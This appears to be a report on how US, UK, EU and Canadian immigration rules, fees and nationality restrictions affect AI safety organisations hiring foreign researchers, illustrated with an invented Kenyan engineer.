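Cap-exempt employers can file an H-1B petition at any time of year. They include universities, research nonprofits, government research organisations and some nonprofits affiliated with universities. A nonprofit counts as a research organisation if basic or applied research is one of its fundamental activities. Until January 2025, research had to be its main activity, which was harder for groups that also train people or campaign to meet. Research in the social sciences counts, so a policy institute can qualify.

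METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI should have strong claims to exemption from the H-1B lottery, because all three are nonprofits that mainly do research. The Center for AI Safety also does advocacy, but the current test allows that. MATS could cite the research its fellows produce, though USCIS might see MATS as a training programme. A campaign group such as PauseAI probably wouldn't qualify. Anthropic and OpenAI have to enter the lottery however much research they do, because they are businesses.

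Some people can get an exempt visa while working for an employer that does not qualify for the exemption. They must spend at least half their working time on duties at a qualifying university or research organisation, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2025). Remote work within the United States can count as work "at" that institution. An advocacy group might therefore be able to hire someone whose main project is a collaboration with a university laboratory, but it could not use this route for an ordinary campaigner.

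The test could become stricter. The American Bazaar reported that DHS has planned a rule to "revise eligibility for cap exemptions". The October and November 2026 newsletters from the Alliance of Business Immigration Lawyers (ABIL, 2026) include no such change among the new rules they summarise. The government's latest proposal for an H-1B fee also keeps the existing categories of exempt employer.

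Candidates can partly check an employer's record of sponsoring visas. The Labor Department publishes the applications in which employers commit to paying H-1B staff a suitable wage, and USCIS publishes petition results by employer. These records are better evidence than a line in a job advert that sponsorship "may be possible". However, an organisation's absence from them proves little, because a small project may hire through a larger charity that handles its payroll.

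The exemption applies only while the worker holds the exempt job. If METR brought Wanjiru, the invented engineer in Nairobi, to Berkeley on an exempt H-1B and Anthropic later wanted to hire her, Anthropic would normally have to enter her in the lottery. This makes it harder for foreign staff at nonprofits to move to the companies that build the most advanced models, which helps the nonprofits keep them.

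### A fee that two judges have blocked

On 19 September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with certain new H-1B petitions. It applied to petitions filed from 21 September for people coming from abroad and was due to last one year, according to Gibson Dunn's *Immigration Task Force*. The American Institute of Physics pointed out that it had no general exemption for universities and other cap-exempt employers, so a nonprofit that could avoid the H-1B lottery might still owe the fee.

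Twenty states sued over the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled that the fee was a tax that Congress had not authorised (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). The government appealed and asked for the fee to be restored meanwhile. In July the appeals court in Boston refused because the government had not shown that it was likely to prove its authority to charge the fee (Mehta, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026).

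DHS then tried a different legal route with *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a regulation proposed on 25 August that would charge $103,265 for every petition subject to the cap. On 19 September Trump extended the original $100,000 requirement to 21 September 2027, although the government could not collect it.

A second judge, Haywood Gilliam in Oakland, ruled against the original fee on 30 September in a case brought by unions, employers and nonprofits. He found that the agencies had not followed the required rule-making procedures. ABIL describes the ruling as a temporary injunction, whereas Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that he cancelled the policies. Either way, employers did not have to pay. The US Chamber of Commerce lost a separate challenge to the president's authority and has appealed, so the Supreme Court may eventually have to decide.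 ABIL's newsletter of 1 November reported no further ruling.

The original fee and the proposed one would affect safety organisations quite differently.

| | $100,000 fee | Proposed $103,265 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential proclamation | DHS regulation |
| Cap-exempt nonprofits | Not exempt as a group | Exempt |
| Companies hiring from abroad | Pay | Pay |
| Companies hiring people already in the US on another type of visa | Do not pay | Pay if the petition is subject to the cap |
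| Position in late 2026 | Blocked while appeals continue | Not yet final |

If DHS finalises its proposal, the fee will apply to cap-subject petitions filed in 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree (2026). It would not apply to extensions or to ordinary moves between H-1B employers. The extra cost would fall on AI companies, which can better afford it, and on nonprofits that do too little research to qualify for the exemption. For a campaign group, the $103,265 fee might equal a junior employee's entire salary, and offering a junior salary would give the group a poor chance in the lottery.

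DHS expects its proposed additional H-1B fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year from 85,000 petitions, according to the USCIS announcement *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee*. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that studies immigration, thinks this estimate is $6.1 billion too high, according to ABIL. The remaining $2.7 billion would come from roughly 26,000 petitions, which implies that most employers would stop applying. Employers willing to pay might then face little competition in the lottery, so the fee could make it easier for a rich AI company to hire from abroad.

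Recent layoffs could also count against an employer. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to consider whether a sponsor had laid off staff in the previous year, or planned to, in ways that harmed similar American workers. Lawyers doubt that the order lets the Labor Department punish most employers for this. But a small nonprofit that lost a grant, cut two research posts and then found money for a foreign specialist might still have to explain the cuts.

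### The O-1, and the case of Zifan Wang

The O-1 is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no lottery and neither of the H-1B fees. An employer or agent must petition for it. A scientist without a major international prize must usually provide at least three of eight types of evidence, such as influential original work, scholarly articles, judging other people's work, or a critical role at a distinguished organisation. A researcher who has well-cited papers and has reviewed for conferences may already have most of this. Wanjiru has less, though her open-source software might count as an original contribution if laboratories use it widely. She would still need two more types of evidence, and a strong reference from a manager does not count as one by itself.

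USCIS denied 7.3% of O petitions in the summer of 2025, up from 5.0% a year earlier, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *Analysis of USCIS Denial Rates for High-Skilled Immigrants and Temporary Visas* (2026). The success rate for AI researchers could still be below nine in ten, because the figures include artists and athletes and leave out refusals at consulates. Lawyers also discourage people with weak cases from applying.

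Zifan Wang, an AI researcher at Meta with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, had studied and worked in the United States for about seven years. While he was visiting family and friends in China, American officials refused him the O-1 visa stamp he needed to return. He said he would move from San Francisco to London and looked forward to meeting people working on AI safety there. NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy*, which reported the case, gives no official reason for the refusal.

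Wang's case shows that the risk continues after someone starts work, though not how often this happens. People who need a new visa stamp to return must apply for one after leaving the country, so their employer could lose them halfway through a project. Some may decide to stop travelling. Doing so would be a serious hardship for Wanjiru if her father needed her in Nairobi.

Losing a job could also become riskier. Many foreign workers, including those on H-1B and O-1 visas, currently have up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor or make other arrangements. In September 2026 DHS proposed abolishing this grace period. De Guzman (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* that some workers could then be deported as soon as they stopped working for their sponsor. Safety nonprofits often depend on a few grants, so a foreign candidate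 would have good reason to ask how long the money will last.

A separate proposal from October 2026 would require employers to prove their case again each time they ask to extend a visa. Currently, USCIS generally respects its earlier decision if the facts have not changed. Under the proposal, an employer could lose a researcher after three years even if the researcher's job and abilities were the same.

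### Fellows and recent graduates

The J-1 exchange visa suits a fellowship because it covers a fixed period of research or training. It has no lottery and needs no USCIS petition. A sponsor approved by the State Department, often a university, certifies the visitor's programme, and the visitor then applies at a consulate. A fellowship provider without that approval has to work through an outside sponsor, which may charge a fee and must be satisfied that the programme fits the rules.

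Some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B, an L-1 or a green card (permanent residence). The rule applies if a government paid for their programme or if their home country has asked for people with their skills to return. The State Department lists those skills by country, and in December 2024 it removed China, India and other countries from the list, which freed many AI researchers from the rule.

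A fellow who is subject to the rule could impress a mentor in Berkeley, be offered a job and be unable to take it. They can apply for a waiver, or for an O-1 from abroad, but both take time and can be refused. Fellows should therefore check whether the rule would apply to them before they accept a J-1. A government grant to the fellowship could trigger the rule when private money would not.

University sponsors are also under pressure. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced an investigation into alleged J-1 fraud at nine universities, including Stanford, MIT and Harvard, and served subpoenas. The universities can still host visitors, but they may become more cautious about unusual arrangements with small outside groups. A 2020 proclamation also still bars some Chinese researchers with links to institutions that the US government associates with China's military.

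Foreigners who study in the United States can start work there much more easily. Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets students on F-1 visas work for 12 months after a degree, and graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can usually add another 24. A safety organisation can therefore employ a computer science graduate for up to three years without sponsoring a visa, although for the last two it must use E-Verify, the government's system for checking the right to work.

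That is also long enough to enter three H-1B lotteries. With the same assumed 15% chance per entry, a graduate in a top-level job would have an 86% chance of winning at least once, compared with 39% for one in a bottom-level job. A cap-exempt nonprofit would not need the lottery, but could use the time to decide whether to sponsor the graduate.

A proposed fee would make this route far less attractive. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one, or $100,000 for the full three years. Universities would have to pay, according to ABIL, though they would presumably try to recover the money from students or employers. The rule was not in force when public comments closed on 9 November 2026. If it survives the likely court challenges, research nonprofits may prefer to file an exempt H-1B petition as soon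 as a student graduates.

### When nationality decides

A proclamation of 16 December 2025 restricted entry to the US for nationals of some countries, regardless of their employer. The National Foundation for American Policy counts 19 countries whose nationals cannot enter on permanent or temporary visas, including Iran, Syria, Sudan, Somalia and Burma. Nationals of 19 others, including Nigeria, Tanzania, Senegal, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, cannot enter as permanent residents or on visitor, student or exchange visas. Nationals of Turkmenistan cannot enter as permanent residents.

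The second list leaves the H-1B and O-1 open. A Nigerian researcher therefore could not come to Berkeley for a fellowship on a J-1 but could, on paper, come for a permanent job. This rules out the trial period a cautious employer would want and allows only the longer commitment.

USCIS made even the permanent job uncertain by suspending its processing of applications from people from 39 countries. It also said it would re-examine cases it had approved since January 2021. Several lawsuits have challenged the suspension, partly because the proclamation restricts entry to the country and doesn't cover applications processed inside it. As of April 2026, when the foundation described the policy, a Nigerian's H-1B petition could remain undecided even though the visa was still available.

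Kenya is on neither list, so Wanjiru could apply. If she had a Tanzanian passport instead, she could not take up an American fellowship on a J-1 and might wait indefinitely for a decision on an H-1B.

Citizens of some countries can use visas that don't require winning the H-1B lottery. Canadians and Mexicans in listed professions can use the TN visa, created under the North American trade agreement. Australians have the E-3, and Chileans and Singaporeans have their own version of the H-1B. A Canadian with an eligible job can apply for TN status at the border and might start within weeks of an offer.

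### The green card

A green card would free a researcher from depending on a single employer, but it is rarely a practical way to fill a vacancy. Under the usual process, an employer must first show the Labor Department that it could not find a suitable American worker, which alone can take a year or more. Even large employers can lose access to this process. In October 2026 the Trump administration suspended eight companies from it, including Microsoft and Adobe.

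Researchers can avoid that stage by applying for an EB-1A or a national interest waiver, neither of which requires an employer. Both have become much harder to get. The EB-1A is a green card for extraordinary ability, with a standard similar to the O-1's. The national interest waiver is for people whose work benefits the country enough to excuse them from needing a job offer.

| Petition | Denied, July–September 2024 | Denied, July–September 2025 | Waiting at end of September 2025 |
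|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1A | 25.6% | 46.6% | 21,157 |
| National interest waiver | 38.8% | 64.3% | 74,392 |

These figures come from the National Foundation for American Policy's analysis of USCIS data. The foundation blames a political crackdown, since denial rates rose without new regulations. A rise in weak applications could also have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain such a large change within one year. By mid-2026 the EB-1A approval rate had fallen to 32%, according to IBTimes UK's *Rejections Surge for Melania Trump's 'Einstein Visa' Category* (2026), citing The Washington Post. USCIS approved the vast majority of O petitions in the most recent quarter the foundation covers, so a researcher who qualifies for a temporary O visa may well fail to get permanent residence.

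Researchers who have lived in the United States for years can still be refused a green card. Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI, had lived there for 12 years when the government refused her one, according to a colleague quoted in Aaj English TV's *Canadian OpenAI researcher denied US green card, says scientist*. The colleague said she would have to leave the country, and another described her as essential to one of OpenAI's models. Their posts give no reason for the refusal, so it is unclear whether it reflected her qualifications or a problem with the application.

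People already in the United States have usually been able to complete a green card application without leaving. IBTimes UK's *Trump Admin Redefines Green Cards To Push Legal Visa Holders Out* (2026) reports that a government memo of May 2026 increased scrutiny of these applications, more than a million of which were already pending. Someone who has to apply from abroad instead may have to stop working in the American office while they wait for a consular interview. If their country is subject to the entry ban, they may be unable to return.

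The government had also paused permanent visas for nationals of 75 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations*. After a court order, the State Department told consulates on 10 September 2026 that the pause was no longer in effect and that they should reconsider applications they had refused because of it.

### An offer made in October

Suppose a ten-person research nonprofit in Berkeley offers Wanjiru a job on 12 October 2026. She has no American degree, which rules out OPT. Assume that basic filing fees are $1,000, a faster USCIS decision costs $3,000, and a lawyer charges $5,000 for an H-1B or $10,000 for an O-1 or EB-1A. Assume also that the consulate in Nairobi takes one to six months to interview her and issue a visa.

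| Route | Likely start | Cost to the employer | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B through the lottery | October 2027 | $6,000, or about $109,000 with the proposed fee | 15% to 48% in the lottery, depending on wage level |
| Cap-exempt H-1B | January to June 2027 | $9,000, or $109,000 if courts restore the original fee | USCIS approved about 98% of all H-1B petitions in 2025 |
| O-1 | February to July 2027 | $14,000 | USCIS approved about 93% of O petitions in mid-2025; lower for Wanjiru |
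| J-1 | January to June 2027 | The sponsor's charges | No petition; suits a fixed-term fellowship only |
| EB-1A green card | Late 2027 or after | $14,000 | USCIS approved 32% of petitions by mid-2026 |

For the cap-exempt H-1B, the nonprofit would spend October getting the Labor Department's approval of its wage commitment, file in early November and expect a decision by early December. The nonprofit's chance of approval is probably below 98%, because that figure includes renewals and large employers with long records. A young organisation has to convince USCIS that research is one of its fundamental activities. Published papers, research grants and job descriptions would help. An O-1 petition would probably be filed about six weeks later, since Wanjiru needs time to collect evidence and expert letters.

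The nonprofit should start with the cap-exempt H-1B. It is the cheapest of the quicker routes to a permanent job, and it does not require proving that Wanjiru is extraordinary. If USCIS rejects its claim to be a research organisation, the nonprofit can still enter her in the March lottery. It would owe the proposed $103,265 only if it won and then filed a petition. It could also employ her in Nairobi through an employer of record while she waits, as FAR.AI does with its staff abroad.

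A higher court could still restore the original fee while the appeals continue. If that happened before the nonprofit filed, hiring Wanjiru from Nairobi could cost an extra $100,000, and a ten-person organisation might have to withdraw the offer. It could make the offer conditional on the fee remaining blocked, but Wanjiru would have to decide when to give notice without knowing whether the offer would stand.

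A ten-person campaign group would not have the exemption, so its main options would be an O-1, for which Wanjiru may not qualify, or the lottery. Even at the highest wage level, she would have about a 50% chance of starting a year after the offer, and the group might owe more than $100,000 if she won. An employer that wanted someone at work within three months, as Apollo Research does, would probably choose the candidate who already had the right to work in the United States, even if Wanjiru had done better on the work test.

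## How do British and European permits, nationality rules and visitor visas limit hiring?

Britain has no visa lottery for skilled workers. If a London employer offered a job to Wanjiru, the invented engineer in Nairobi, she could probably start within two or three months. The job would have to pay a minimum salary, and she would have to pay large charges in advance. A government job might be closed to her because of her nationality or where she has lived. As a Kenyan, she would also need a visa to visit London for a trial before any offer.

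### Three ways to work in Britain

Most foreign staff need a Skilled Worker visa, which ties them to an employer with a sponsor licence from the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The government's guide, *Skilled Worker visa*, lists the minimum salary as £41,700 a year or the "going rate" for the occupation, whichever is higher. The going rate is the median wage for that kind of work and is meant to stop employers from underpaying foreign staff, according to the Migration Advisory Committee's *Review of salary requirements*. With a few exceptions, the job must also count as highly skilled. Research and software engineering qualify, but some operations jobs, such as managing an office, may not.

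The salary rule hardly affects well-funded employers. MATS, for example, pays senior research managers in London at least £105,000. A small charity hiring a junior policy researcher could struggle more to meet it. In the government's example, a job paying £42,000 does not qualify because its going rate is £45,000.

The minimum salary falls to 70% of the going rate for people under 26, recent students in Britain and some postdoctoral researchers, and to 80% for people with a relevant doctorate in science or technology. All of them must still earn at least £33,400. In the government's example, a candidate with such a doctorate would need £36,000, provided the occupation was eligible for the discount. People who use the 70% rate can stay for at most four years.

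The salary rules should soon become easier to meet. From spring 2027, the government plans to lower going rates from the median wage to the 25th percentile, the wage that three-quarters of workers exceed. It will also update the general minimum, according to *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*, an October 2026 legal news report from Electronic Immigration Network.

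A charity or small company pays £611 for a sponsor licence, and a larger employer pays £1,682. Scotland's Migration Service lists a further £525 for each worker's certificate of sponsorship. Many employers also owe an immigration skills charge, which comes to £1,440 over three years for a charity or small company and £3,960 for a larger one. *UK visa sponsorship for employers* warns that an employer who makes the worker pay this charge can lose its licence.

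Safety organisations can often avoid the skills charge when they hire researchers. The government exempts several research occupations, including code 2119, a miscellaneous category of scientists. For Skilled Worker visas, this code covers researchers at research organisations other than universities, according to a note in *Scale-up*, a government table of going rates. A nonprofit like Apollo Research or GovAI could therefore sponsor a researcher without paying the charge, but would probably owe it for a software engineer or a recruiter.

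The Global Talent visa does not require a sponsor, a job offer or a minimum salary. Applicants usually need an endorsement from an expert body that recognises them as a leader or potential leader in their field. *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader* gives an endorsement decision time of two weeks for people with an eligible academic job, fellowship or research grant, and five weeks for those who need peer review. A visa application from abroad usually takes another three weeks. Holders can change jobs without telling the Home Office, so a researcher could leave a university for a safety group and later move to Google DeepMind.

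Britain issued 6,655 Global Talent visas in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026). The Migration Advisory Committee's *Talent routes review* (2026) found in November that the visa was largely meeting its objectives. Academics are its main users, Electronic Immigration Network reported, but the visa also covers digital technology. The government has expanded one of the visa's pathways so that more than 100 research-intensive businesses can use it to bring in scientists and engineers.

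The High Potential Individual visa is for recent graduates of leading foreign universities and does not require a job offer either. According to *High Potential Individual (HPI) visa*, applicants must have received their degree within the past five years from a university on the official list for the year they graduated. The visa lasts two years, or three for people with a doctorate, and nobody can have it twice. Chambers, a legal publisher, reported an annual cap of 8,000 and 2,145 visas granted in the latest 12 months of data, so the cap should exclude few people. The government plans to raise the cap and expand the list to the world's top 150 institutions.

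The table compares the costs for someone applying from abroad, including the health surcharge of £1,035 a year. The figures are for a charity sponsoring its first worker, for three years.

| | Skilled Worker | Global Talent | High Potential Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer | From a licensed employer | Not needed | Not needed |
| Main test | The job's salary and skill level | Endorsement or a major prize | Recent degree from a listed university |
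| Applicant's costs | £3,924 for three years | £3,871 for three years | £3,202 for two years |
| Charity's costs | £1,136 for a researcher, £2,576 for most other staff | None | None |

The Skilled Worker figure uses the £819 application fee that the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gave for April. UK Visas and Immigration's *UK visa fees* (2014), a list the agency keeps up to date, has a newer table for 8 October 2026, so some application fees may have changed.

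Sponsoring a researcher in Britain for three years costs the charity and the researcher a combined £5,060, or about $6,800, before any lawyer's fee. Sponsorship in Berkeley is no more expensive, since the cap-exempt H-1B in Wanjiru's American example cost $4,000 plus $5,000 for a lawyer. Britain's advantages are that employers can predict the result and that companies and campaign groups can use the same visa as research nonprofits.

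### Which visa suits whom

The High Potential Individual visa is the simplest choice for a junior researcher with a recent degree from a university such as MIT. A small charity could hire them without a sponsor licence and would have two years to decide whether to sponsor them. The visa does little for people who studied in poorer countries, because the government takes its list of eligible universities from global rankings. The first list, in 2022, included no African universities. Wanjiru, who has been working for eight years, would not qualify in any case because her degree is too old.

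A senior researcher with a strong publication record should usually try for a Global Talent visa, which does not tie them to one employer. Wanjiru could apply under digital technology, using her open-source software as evidence. If the endorsing body turned her down, she could still apply for a Skilled Worker visa, and the salary an AI safety organisation was likely to offer an engineer with her experience should be high enough to qualify.

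For a small charity, the delay may matter more than the licence fee. The Home Office decides most licence applications in under eight weeks, and a Skilled Worker visa usually takes about three more from abroad. Together these can take about 11 weeks, nearly all of the three months in which Apollo Research aims to have a new employee at work. Employers can pay an extra £750 for a licence decision in ten working days, but only a limited number can use this service each day. A charity that expects to hire from abroad would do better to get its licence before it advertises.

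Candidates will also want to know how soon they can settle permanently. In November 2026 the Home Office confirmed a plan to link the waiting time to earnings. Salmon (2026), in *How earned settlement will affect UK research*, reported that people would wait five years if they had earned at least £50,271 in three of the previous five years. People earning more than £125,000, and a "highest talent group" that the government has not yet defined, would wait three years. Most other Skilled Worker visa holders would wait ten years.

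A technical researcher at a well-funded organisation would probably qualify for one of the faster paths to settlement, while a junior employee of a small charity might have to wait a decade. The change would also apply to people already in Britain. Partners who arrive together can still settle together if they meet the requirements, which matters to the mid-career people employers say they need. The Home Office had not published the detailed rules when Salmon wrote.

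A foreign worker who loses a sponsored job in Britain usually has 60 days to find another. The British government wants to give the highest-skilled workers up to six months, while the American government has proposed abolishing its 60-day period. A candidate choosing between two small nonprofits with short grants, one in London and one in the United States, could reasonably prefer London for this reason alone.

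### The EU and Canada

Every EU country except Denmark and Ireland offers the EU Blue Card, a work and residence permit. Applicants need a contract or firm offer of at least six months and normally a degree, although experienced IT specialists can qualify without one. Each country sets its own minimum salary, which in Germany for 2026 is €50,700, or about €45,900 for recent graduates and shortage occupations, including much IT work. Wanjiru would have little trouble qualifying for a job in Berlin. The card would not let her work anywhere in the EU straight away, because holders must normally spend a year in the first country before moving to a second under simplified rules.

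Canada can be faster. Its Global Talent Stream, which covers software engineers and some other specialists, aims to process the employer's application in ten working days and the work permit in two weeks. The employer must promise to benefit the Canadian labour market, for example by training local staff. Toronto and Montreal have many AI researchers but few AI safety employers, so the stream would help the field more if Berkeley organisations opened Canadian offices.

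### Government posts

The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation each restrict at least some posts by nationality, so a work permit is not enough for some of the most influential jobs. Together, the three had about 135 of the 1,100 staff in McAleese's 2025 headcount, or one in eight.

The British institute is the most open to foreign applicants, because the civil service nationality rules cover only its non-technical roles. A Brazilian could therefore test a model for dangerous abilities but might not be allowed to run the institute's events. The nationality rule seems to depend on the terms of employment rather than on how sensitive the work is, since the technical work is often more sensitive.

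Security vetting officials check a candidate's criminal record, finances and associations, and they can't easily do this for years spent abroad. The institute therefore usually wants recent British residence, and more years of it for higher levels of clearance. This requirement can also exclude British citizens, such as someone who has spent the past decade at a laboratory in San Francisco.

The European AI Office recruits many of its specialists as contract agents, who are temporary employees of the European Commission. EU staff rules require contract agents to be citizens of an EU country unless the Commission makes an exception. A Blue Card does not satisfy this rule and, since Brexit, neither does British citizenship. This limits the office's recruitment from the UK, which has Europe's largest AI safety hub.

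The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. A 1976 executive order restricts most permanent federal civil service jobs to American citizens and nationals. Agencies can sometimes hire a foreigner if they cannot find a qualified citizen, but they must also obey Congress's limits on paying non-citizens. Congressional offices can employ some green card holders, including those seeking citizenship, but rarely anyone on a student or temporary work visa.

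A security clearance normally requires citizenship. A researcher with a green card must usually wait another five years to become a citizen, and many researchers now fail to get a green card. Foreigners who want to influence American policy soon are better off at a think tank, university or nonprofit, where an ordinary work visa is enough. They can write proposals and brief congressional staff there, but they cannot draft rules inside an agency.

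Governments have good reasons for some of these limits. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require classified knowledge, and a spy in the testing team could learn about both the weapon and the model's weaknesses. American export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. These arguments are much weaker for staff who never see sensitive material, such as organisers of public workshops.

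Secondments, in which one organisation lends an employee to another, seldom avoid the restrictions. The borrowed employee works in the same building and may read the same documents as permanent staff, so an agency will usually want the same checks. Officials seconded to the Commission by EU countries are normally EU citizens too. NIST hosts foreign guest researchers, but they need security approval.

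Government bodies can use foreign staff more easily through contracts than through direct hiring. A contractor's foreign staff can contribute to a project if the contract allows it and the work isn't classified. The British institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which brought in outside groups including Apollo Research and the team that became METR. In 2025 the European AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on the risks of advanced models.

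Grants are even easier for someone who cannot move, because the researcher stays in their own country and the government receives the results. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, funds research in several countries with grants of up to £1 million. A grant could support Wanjiru's work in Nairobi if she had a suitable institution to apply through. But grant holders do not get access to unreleased models or a say in how the institute uses their findings, which may be the main attractions of a government job.

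### Visiting before there is an offer

One of the career changers interviewed in 2026 pointed out that in-person work tests lasting several days are difficult for candidates outside a few countries. They have to arrange travel, time away from their commitments and possibly a visa, without knowing whether they will get the job.

A Canadian invited to a trial in London needs only an electronic travel authorisation, which cost £20 from April 2026. Wanjiru would pay £135 for a visitor visa, give her fingerprints at an application centre and typically wait about three weeks. She would also have to convince an official that she would leave Britain at the end of her visit, which is harder because she is trying to get a job there. If the official refused, she would have to declare the refusal in later applications.

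Even with permission to visit, she might not be allowed to do the trial. British visitors can attend interviews, meetings and conferences, but they cannot do a work placement or work for a British organisation, paid or unpaid. The American business visitor visa, the B-1, also allows interviews and conferences but not ordinary work for an American employer. The same limits apply to people who do not need a visa, so a French candidate could also break the rules by doing the trial.

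Whether a trial counts as work depends on what the candidate does. Two days of artificial exercises, used only to assess the candidate, resemble a long interview. Two weeks of fixing bugs in the employer's software look much more like a job. An employer can normally refund travel costs, but paying the candidate makes it harder to argue that the trial isn't work. That is probably why METR makes its pay for trials subject to visa restrictions. A candidate without the right to work may have to do a trial unpaid when local candidates are paid for it.

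The American entry restrictions that bar Nigerians from J-1 fellowships also bar them from visitor visas, so a Nigerian could not come to Berkeley even for a two-day trial. An employer such as METR would have to hold the trial by video or in a third country.

People meet future employers, collaborators and referees at conferences. In 2018, Black in AI, an organisation that supports Black researchers, held a workshop in Montreal at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The organisers said that about half of the roughly 200 people who had applied for visas to attend had been refused or were still waiting shortly before it began. Canada refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers the following year, when NeurIPS was in Vancouver.

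Some organisers have since moved events closer to the people affected. The International Conference on Learning Representations, another major machine-learning meeting, took place in Rwanda in 2023. In 2025 NeurIPS added an official site in Mexico City alongside its main one in San Diego, partly because American visas were hard to get.

No large AI conference appears to publish how many participants it loses to visa refusals, so the recent figures here are for visitors in general. In 2024 the Schengen countries, which include most of the EU, refused about 15% of short-stay visa applications worldwide but 46% of those made in Nigeria. Researchers with an invitation and a salaried job are probably refused less often than the average applicant.

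## What has been tried to widen the pool, and has it worked?

An employer that cannot bring a candidate from Nairobi to Berkeley can employ her in Nairobi. Other organisations run fellowships online, train people where they live, or test applicants before asking who can vouch for them. Several have clearly reached people far from the hubs, but hardly anyone has checked whether those people would have found jobs in AI safety anyway.

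### Paying someone in another country

An organisation can pay someone abroad in four main ways. It can use an employer of record, which runs the payroll for a fee. It can contract with a self-employed person, who sends invoices. It can register its own local company or charity and employ people through that. Or it can make a grant to an independent researcher, who then has no employer.

FAR.AI offers three of the four. According to one version of its *Research Scientist* advert, it employs people directly in the United States and Singapore, and hires people elsewhere through an employer of record or as contractors. The version on its website mentions direct employment only in the United States, so the Singapore option may not apply to every vacancy.

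Contracting is the quickest option to arrange, but an organisation risks misclassifying an employee as a contractor. Apart Research advertised for an *AI Safety Operations Contractor* (now closed) to work remotely, part-time or full-time, as an executive assistant and run much of the group's operations. Tax offices and courts usually look at how a person works, whatever the contract calls them. A full-time assistant who answers to one boss and keeps that boss's hours can look very much like an employee. If the authorities decided that a contractor was really an employee, the organisation could owe back taxes, holiday pay and penalties. A contractor who sets their own hours and has several clients poses much less risk.

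According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows should regard their stipends as private grants for independent research, and may owe tax in the country where they are resident. Other researchers live on grants for a year or more. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research used the Long-Term Future Fund's records to estimate that supporting a researcher this way costs about $80,000 a year.

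| | Employer of record | Contractor | Local entity | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | Deducted from pay | The worker's responsibility | Deducted from pay | The recipient's responsibility |
| Leave, sick pay and pension | At least the legal minimum | Only what the contract provides | At least the legal minimum | None |
| Main drawback for the organisation | A fee for every employee | Misclassification | Fixed costs and annual filings | Little control over the work |
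| Example | FAR.AI in most countries | Apart Research | FAR.AI in Singapore | MATS |

If an employer of record charged $600 a month, hiring Wanjiru would cost $7,200 a year on top of her salary and any contributions that Kenyan law requires. That is less than the $9,000 for a cap-exempt H-1B, but the organisation would pay it every year. If a Kenyan entity cost $30,000 a year to run, it would be cheaper once the organisation had five employees there. Few safety organisations have five people in one foreign country. An entity may also be able to sponsor visas for the country it is in, so a researcher who could not enter the United States might join colleagues in Singapore instead.

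Under all of these arrangements, the safety organisation still has to control which of its systems a worker in Nairobi, for example, can access, and make sure that the contracts give it ownership of the code. The Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, largely avoids the access problem. Fellows work mainly with openly available models and services that any customer can buy, so most projects need little access to Anthropic's own systems. This approach would suit much of the field's research, but not the testing of unreleased models.

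Hiring abroad does not necessarily make the search more open. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, advertised a one-year research post on AI security, *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, with a salary of up to $200,000. IAPS could employ people in most countries but preferred Washington. The hiring round was closed, and IAPS asked readers to send the advert to strong candidates and not to post it publicly. Wanjiru could have done the job from Nairobi, but she would have needed a friend in the field to tell her about it.

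### Fellowships from a distance

A fellowship could give Wanjiru the mentor and reference she lacks, if she could take part. The three best-paid programmes here all prefer people to work from an office. MATS provides J-1 visas for Berkeley. Anthropic's terms for its mid-2026 cohorts required fellows to have their own permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Astra, a six-month fellowship, supports J-1 visas and some foreign students already in the United States, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

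Three others are mainly remote. SPAR pairs part-time researchers with mentors for three months, and AI Safety Camp forms teams around projects for about as long. Apart Research runs weekend research competitions online and a remote fellowship for promising teams.

| Programme | Where fellows work | Visa help | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | Berkeley or London; remote for exceptional candidates | J-1 for Berkeley, none for London | $1,600 a week, housing and travel |
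| Anthropic Fellows, mid-2026 | Berkeley, London, or remote within three countries | None | $3,850 a week in the United States |
| Astra, autumn 2026 | Berkeley; London for people already in Britain; remote in rare cases | J-1 and student visas | $8,400 a month |
| SPAR, 2026 | Remote | Not needed | – |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | Remote | Not needed | Stipends for people on low incomes |
| Apart Research | Remote | Not needed | – |

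MATS has changed how it brings people to Berkeley. An earlier version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* told foreigners they could apply for B-1 visitor visas. The J-1 suits a fellowship better, despite the two-year rule that applies to some visitors. MATS also offers London, as it did in 2026, to people who cannot get an American visa, but it does not help them get a British one. A French fellow might need only an electronic travel authorisation, while a Nigerian, whom the United States currently bars from J-1 visas, would have to get a British visa without MATS's support. The fallback is therefore most useful to people with strong passports. Still, roughly half of MATS's fellows come from outside the United States, so its help with visas and travel reaches many people.

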